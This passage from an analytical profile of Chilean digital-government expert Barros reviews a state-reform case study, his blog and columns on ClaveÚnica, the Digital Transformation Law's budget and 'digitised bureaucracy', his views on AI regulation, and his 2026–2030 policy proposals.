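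The survey went to more than 200 people, of whom 77 replied. They scored each area from 1 (went back a lot) to 5 (advanced a lot), with 3 for no change. The state's use of information technology averaged 3.6 and public purchasing 3.7, so the respondents saw moderate progress in digital government. Foreign relations scored highest, at 3.9, and municipal management lowest, at 2.7. Small differences between the scores mean little, because many respondents had run or advised the institutions they were judging and they had to remember events from as far back as 1990.

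### What the study found about digital government

According to the case study, Chile connected its people to the internet faster than it organised its digital policy. The share of homes with internet access rose from 4.4% in 1999 to 91.9% in 2021. Chile led Latin America in four of the eleven United Nations assessments of digital government between 2003 and 2022. Uruguay led in five and has been ahead since 2014.

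The team linked Uruguay's success to stability. Uruguay had kept the same person in charge of digital government, while Chile had gone through as many as ten. Chile had also spread responsibility across about seven institutions. Stable leadership probably helped, since it lets one team finish what it starts. But the comparison can't show how much, because Uruguay is much smaller and a government has little reason to replace an official whose results keep improving.

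The most visible success was ClaveÚnica, the digital identity that people use to sign in to public services. Thirteen million people had one by 2021, after the pandemic closed many offices. By January 2025 there were 15.7 million active accounts, according to Cabello, and people could use them for 1,787 procedures at 376 institutions. This growth makes failures more serious, because a fault in ClaveÚnica can now shut people out of hundreds of services. The team wanted the state to run it with adequate backup and monitoring.

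The case study found the original budget and deadlines for the Digital Transformation Law unrealistic. Gabriel Boric's government had to extend the deadlines and seek an IDB loan of about US$100 million. The study blames the budget office, Dipres, for underestimating what technology costs and cutting projects without understanding the consequences. On a scale from −2 to +2, it gives Dipres the lowest score for 2018–2023, but the survey respondents rated Dipres the second most helpful of 28 institutions and factors in state reform as a whole. The two judgements are compatible, because an office that controls spending well could be good for public finances and bad for software projects. The criticism is more credible because Dipres belongs to the ministry that paid for the study.

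The verdict on Chile's digital agendas is less independent, because Barros had helped to run the 2007–2012 strategy. According to the case study, governments since 2004 had tended to treat the agendas as finished products instead of using them to guide their work. That criticism covers his strategy too, but the case study describes only the agendas of 2013 and 2015 as having had little impact. The comparison may be accurate, but it would be more credible from an independent source.

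The study's recommendations include a digital government agency, as Barros had proposed in 2015, but his version would have both set the rules and run the shared platforms. In the executive summary for Subsecretaría de Hacienda, the team recommends a separate directorate to run the platforms, because setting policy and operating large systems require different staff and ways of working. The new design is more consistent with Barros's 2010 objection to Subtel's double role. An agency that both writes technical standards and sells services has a similar conflict, since it can write standards that suit its own products.

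## The blog, press columns and policy proposals

Barros has publicly argued for changes like these for more than a decade, mostly on a blog under his own name. It is unclear when the blog began, but it was running by December 2011, when he cited two of its posts in an article for Política Digital, a magazine on government technology. He also sat on the magazine's editorial board.

### The blog and the press

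The blog is mostly about how the Chilean state plans, pays for and runs its technology. Barros has written there about the budget of the Digital Government Division, then the office in charge of digital policy, and has compared it with its Uruguayan counterpart. Other posts cover ClaveÚnica and how the state could stop asking people for certificates.

He also uses the site as an archive. It holds the text of a 2018 bill to reform notaries and *Caso Desarrollo Digital* (2025), the digital government case study from the review of state reform. It also includes *Notarios* (Barros, 2018), a report he wrote at the request of Chile's competition authority on how notaries could work with newer technology. The archive is useful because digital policy has moved between ministries so often that official copies can be hard to find. But Barros chooses what to keep, so it is probably most complete on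 the subjects he worked on.

His writing for other outlets includes the 2010 article in Bits de Ciencia, a 2014 post on the Inter-American Development Bank's blog and occasional press columns. In an April 2022 column for El Desconcierto, a Chilean news site, he described the state's digital transformation as unfinished. He later cited the column to support an "enterprise architecture" for the state, a common plan for how public bodies' processes, data and systems fit together.

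In an earlier column, published in El Mercurio in September 2018, Barros and Claudio Agostini of the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez discussed the finances of the government's plan to have every shop issue electronic receipts. Barros reproduced part of the column in a longer paper, *Algunas dudas sobre grandes proyectos de Modernización del Estado* (2018). Dipres, the budget office, expected the plan to raise US$1,181 million once fully in force and to cost the tax service no more than US$13.5 million over five years. Its estimate did not include the shops' costs. Barros calculated that nearly 700,000 microenterprises would have to spend about US$370 million in three years on devices and their running costs.

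The sum is small compared with the expected revenue, so it is a weak argument against the reform, but it does raise the question of who should pay. The cost would take a significant share of sales only for the smallest microenterprises, though Barros thought it would do so for microenterprises in general. He assumed running costs of 3.6 UF a year (the UF is an inflation-indexed Chilean unit of account). That is 0.15% of sales for a shop at the upper limit for microenterprises, 2,400 UF a year, and 7.5% for a kiosk that sells 48 UF. The kiosk's owner might well prefer to evade the tax, as Barros feared.

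### Digitised bureaucracy

Barros's most persistent criticism is that agencies put their paperwork online without asking whether anyone needs it. He was already calling this "digitalizando la burocracia" (digitising bureaucracy) in 2011. Digital government in Latin America had begun largely with taxes, public purchasing and access to information, and he thought the reasons were practical. Tax agencies had money and well-paid staff, and a paper form could cost ten times as much to process as an electronic one. Tax agencies wanted to collect more revenue more efficiently, and purchasing offices wanted the state to buy more efficiently, both sensible aims that start from the state's needs.

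In his 2016 interview with Tesoro, Barros said governments had designed their services for "captive clients" and had only recently begun to involve users in improving them. He named tax and public purchasing systems as the main examples, though he was a defender of ChileCompra.

Barros's standard example of digitised bureaucracy is the online certificate. Suppose a woman applies for a housing benefit and the ministry wants proof that she is married. She used to queue at the civil registry for a certificate and take it to the ministry. Now she downloads it from one website and uploads it to another. This saves her a trip, but she is still passing information between two state offices, when the ministry could have asked the registry directly. If the registry measures its progress by the number of certificates it issues online, it counts this unnecessary step as progress.

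Online certificates are more useful than this criticism suggests. Some people need one for a bank, an employer or a foreign consulate, which may not have access to the registry's data. Downloading it saves a long trip for people who live hours from the nearest office. Connecting two agencies' systems also takes agreements and common standards, so a certificate may be the best service available for years. Barros's argument is strongest where one public body issues a certificate only so that another can read it.

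Other specialists have been more positive about what the state has put online. In El Mercurio's *Expertos destacan digitalización e institucionalidad pero advierten que se están acumulando pendientes* (2025), the experts consulted all valued digitisation and singled out ClaveÚnica most often. Both views can be right, since a procedure can be easy to complete and still be unnecessary.

### Citizen-centred services

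Barros proposes designing public services around what a person needs rather than around the agency that provides them. In the 2014 post *¿Qué significan servicios ciudadano-céntricos?*, he described this as thinking more about demand than supply. He gave Tesoro four elements of this approach.

A *meta-trámite* is a whole errand, made up of separate *trámites*, each a dealing with one office. A man whose mother has died might have to register the death, stop her pension and transfer her car. He wants to settle her affairs, and each step is useful to him only because it supplies information for that purpose. Barros thinks the state should organise the service around the whole chain of steps.

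Services should also work through several channels (*multicanalidad*). If someone starts online, gets stuck and goes to a counter, the official there should be able to see the steps already completed. This requires offices, call centres and websites to share records and procedures, which is harder than opening another website.

The third element is accessibility and usability. Barros complained that agencies write their instructions in legal language, design for an imaginary user who is far from the national average, and neglect older people, indigenous peoples and people with disabilities. He thought part of the problem was that public officials dislike the word "client" and so do not think of the public as people they must satisfy every day.

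This diagnosis is doubtful. A shop tries to please its clients because they can leave, but someone applying for a state pension has nowhere else to go. A new word would change little unless agencies also lost something by serving people badly. In 2011 Barros had written that most digital services in the region followed a managerial model, in which the state treats citizens as clients. If so, officials had already adopted the idea without curing the problem.

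The last element is co-production, in which the state provides a service together with companies or community organisations. Barros said some Nordic countries had developed this extensively and that it could improve coverage and quality. He did not discuss who would be accountable to the public when a shared service failed. Co-production is the easiest of the four elements to leave out, because a government could run all services itself and still organise them around people's needs. Its agencies would have to exchange data to organise services this way, which is why Barros cares so much about interoperability.

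### The cost of the Digital Transformation Law

Barros welcomed the bill that became the Digital Transformation Law, but he doubted its budget from the start. In 2018 Dipres estimated that the shared platforms still missing, such as those for digital identity, document management and electronic signatures, would cost US$4.8 million over three years. Barros had once evaluated the design of just one such platform, a system for managing citizens' dealings with the state, for a much smaller country. It would have cost nearly US$6 million over five years. Dipres also allowed US$33,761 a year to help the whole state change how it worked, or about US$200 for each institution. Barros admitted that he did not know how much of the platforms remained to be built, and he wanted Dipres to publish its assumptions so that anyone could repeat the calculation.

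By December 2022 the government had extended the deadlines. Barros called the original ones "de locos" (crazy) and supported the change. But in *Desafíos de la Implementación de la ley de TD* (2022) he concluded that the money was still far too little for 671 public bodies, from large ministries to small town halls. He roughly estimated that digitising procedures would cost US$100 million, and at least double that if the municipalities and the law's other requirements were included.

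Barros took his prices from at least two software companies that sell to the state, and such companies benefit when governments expect high costs. But even if their prices were double what the work should cost, US$4.8 million would be about a tenth of the lower estimate. Gabriel Boric's government sought a loan of about US$100 million from the Inter-American Development Bank, which also suggests that Barros had the scale roughly right.

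Defenders of the official figure told him that it covered only extra spending and that agencies could redirect money from their normal budgets. Barros replied that 80% or 90% of those budgets went to current operations. His reply is convincing for a small municipality, which has almost nothing to spare, but less convincing for a large ministry, where a tenth of the budget could pay for a great deal of software.

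The Digital Government Division's budget was due to grow by 64% in 2023, to about US$10 million. Uruguay has about a fifth of Chile's population, but its agency's budget averaged US$33.6 million, roughly 17 times as much per person. Barros worried most about ClaveÚnica. It handled almost three times as many transactions as Chile's cash machine network, and officials had told him that three people managed it.

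*eID Política Digital 2022* (2022), a set of slides on the blog, puts the annual cost of a username and password at US$10 per user, citing a study that Barros wrote with Alejandro Pareja and others for the Inter-American Development Bank. At that price, ClaveÚnica, which has more than 15 million users according to the OECD, would cost at least US$150 million a year, 15 times the division's 2023 budget. The unit cost is probably too high for a system of that size, but three people is still very few for a service that so many others depend on.

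Barros's other objection was that the law was really a digitisation law. After a period of preparation, agencies must move through six phases: official communications, notifications, applications, case files, the scanning of paper documents and finally interoperability. They therefore build electronic versions of their forms before they exchange the data that would make some of those forms unnecessary. Barros warned that the state could digitise every procedure this way and still take longer to answer people. More broadly, he said that Congress passes laws with no clear strategy or resources for carrying them out, a problem he called a lack of "Vitamin I", for implementation.

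He also thought hundreds of municipalities should not each have to digitise the same procedures. A central body could build common systems with their help and run them on their behalf. This would spare small municipalities most of the technical work, though poor connections in remote areas would remain a problem.

### Regulating AI

In October 2023 Barros discussed AI regulation in the slides for a talk, *Regulando la IA* (2023). He began with a question from his work as a court expert: in his opinion, was the device in the picture a computer? He left the answer out of the slides. The question is difficult because a telephone, a television and a cash register can all contain a processor and run software. If a law applies only to "computers", a verdict may depend on what the expert counts as one.

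Barros argued that laws change more slowly than the technology they cover. Chile's computer crime law dated from 1993, before Google and Facebook, and its 2009 transparency law was written with texts in mind, not data or algorithms. He also argued that legislators could act too early. His example was the 2021 law on neurorights, which concerns technology that acts on the brain, because nobody could yet foresee how that technology would develop.

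He then reviewed an AI bill before Congress. He thought it defined AI so loosely that it could stop innovation, and that another article was vague enough to allow arbitrary decisions. Developers would need permission before developing, selling or distributing a system. An expert committee would have to assess every AI project, but the bill made no provision for the effort this would take. It also did not account for the fact that many AI platforms are international and only their use is local. The title mentioned robotic systems, but none of the articles did.

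Barros's most persuasive objection is to requiring permission before development. A small company would have to wait for a committee's approval before it knew whether its idea worked, and a check before release could prevent most of the harm. His complaint about penalties is weaker. He called the punishment for developing or distributing systems of "unacceptable risk" disproportionate, but a heavy penalty is reasonable if the risk really is unacceptable. His objection makes more sense if the definitions are so vague that a developer could break the law without knowing it.

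José Antonio Kast's government, which took office in March 2026, planned to replace the bill's entire text, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the version Boric's government had promoted "incongruente" (incongruous) and preferred the approach of the United States or Singapore to the European model of preventing risks and prohibiting some uses. Experts warned that it would be difficult to reduce bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected, as Corvalán (2026) reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley*. By November the bill was advancing in the Senate but was not yet law. According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026), the aim was to regulate each technology in proportion to its context and actual impact. This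 is closer to what Barros wanted in 2023, but there is no evidence that he influenced it.

On the same slides, Barros listed himself as a director of OptIA, an observatory for algorithmic transparency and inclusion, and of Espacio Público, a Chilean think tank. He had already listed the Espacio Público post in his December 2022 paper. In Spanish, *director* can mean a board member or the head of an organisation, so these titles do not show that he ran either one.

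### Proposals for 2026–2030

In June 2025, before the presidential election, Barros drafted a digital programme for the next government, with eleven proposals followed by a list of commitments. There is no sign that Kast's government has responded to it, or that Barros has published a press column since March 2026.

| Area | Target |
|---|---|
| Digital agency | A bill in the government's first 100 days |
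| Interoperability | In use for 90% of the procedures that need it |
| Online services | 80% of procedures fully digital, with 75% satisfaction |
| Artificial intelligence | 30% of routine administrative processes automated |
| Staff | 50,000 officials trained and 5,000 new specialist posts |
| Cybersecurity | Up-to-date plans in every institution by 2028 |
| Participation | Digital participation in 50% of the main public policies |
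| Territorial gap | A cut of at least 15% in one proposal and 50% in another |

The proposal for a national agency builds on Barros's 2010 proposal for an undersecretariat, with which he began arguing for a permanent institution. The agency would have technical and budgetary autonomy, a board drawn from several sectors and a budget guaranteed by law for several years. These features would protect it from the changes of leadership that interrupted earlier policies, but would also make it harder for an elected government to correct the agency if it performed badly.

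The agency would set policy and manage the state's most critical technology projects, a double role much like the one Barros had criticised at Subtel. He also wanted a secure operating model for cross-government digital services such as ClaveÚnica, but did not say whether the agency or a separate body should run them.

Barros gives no starting figures for any of the targets, so readers cannot tell which are ambitious. The goal of 90% interoperability would be modest if 85% of the procedures that need it already had it, but very ambitious if only 20% did. The target is also easier to meet if officials decide that few procedures need interoperability. In the list of commitments, Barros drops the limit to procedures that need it and says that 90% of all procedures should follow the principle of asking people for information only once.

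The two territorial targets do not strictly contradict each other, since a 50% cut is also "at least 15%". They may refer to different gaps, because one belongs to a programme for strengthening local institutions and the other to regional digital agendas, but Barros defines neither gap. If ministries had digitised 80% of their procedures and municipalities 40%, the gap would be 40 percentage points. A 15% cut would reduce it to 34 points and a 50% cut to 20, so a government could claim to have met the smaller target while falling far short of the larger one.

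He also asked for full implementation, presumably of the Digital Transformation Law, in central government but only 60% in local government. Under the calendar he described in 2022, municipalities had to digitise all their procedures by December 2025. The 60% target is probably realistic, but setting it means accepting that many municipalities will break the law for years.

Barros does not cost the individual proposals. He asks for investment of "up to" 1% of GDP, which would be roughly US$3 billion if it refers to one year's output. That is about 15 times his own 2022 estimate of at least US$200 million for the law. He does not say whether the 1% is annual or includes existing state spending, and "up to" sets no minimum. The omission is surprising because he had criticised Dipres for publishing figures that nobody could check. It is more forgivable in a draft than in an official report to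 Congress, but a finance minister would still have to estimate the costs from scratch.

The AI target conflicts with his older criticism of digitised bureaucracy. The easiest way to automate 30% of routine processes is to begin with the simplest, such as issuing certificates. An agency could use AI to produce thousands of certificates that nobody should need and count them towards the goal. It would be better to remove unnecessary steps before deciding what to automate.

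Barros also proposed an ethical framework for AI in the public sector and a register of public algorithms with rules for their use. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Algoritmos en el Estado qué y cuánto sabemos* (2025) cites a Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez study that counted 117 algorithms in the Chilean state, and notes that algorithms can help decide who gets priority for health care or the last place at a public school. The following year, the state's transparency council asked 18 institutions about matters such as manuals, audits, outside contractors and the protection of personal data, and found gaps in the information, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026).

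A family could learn from a public register of algorithms that one had affected its school application and which institution was responsible. Barros set a target for automation but not for the register. A government that followed only his targets would therefore have a reason to install more algorithms but not to disclose them. A deadline for publishing an entry on each of the 117 algorithms already counted would help correct this and would be easy to check.
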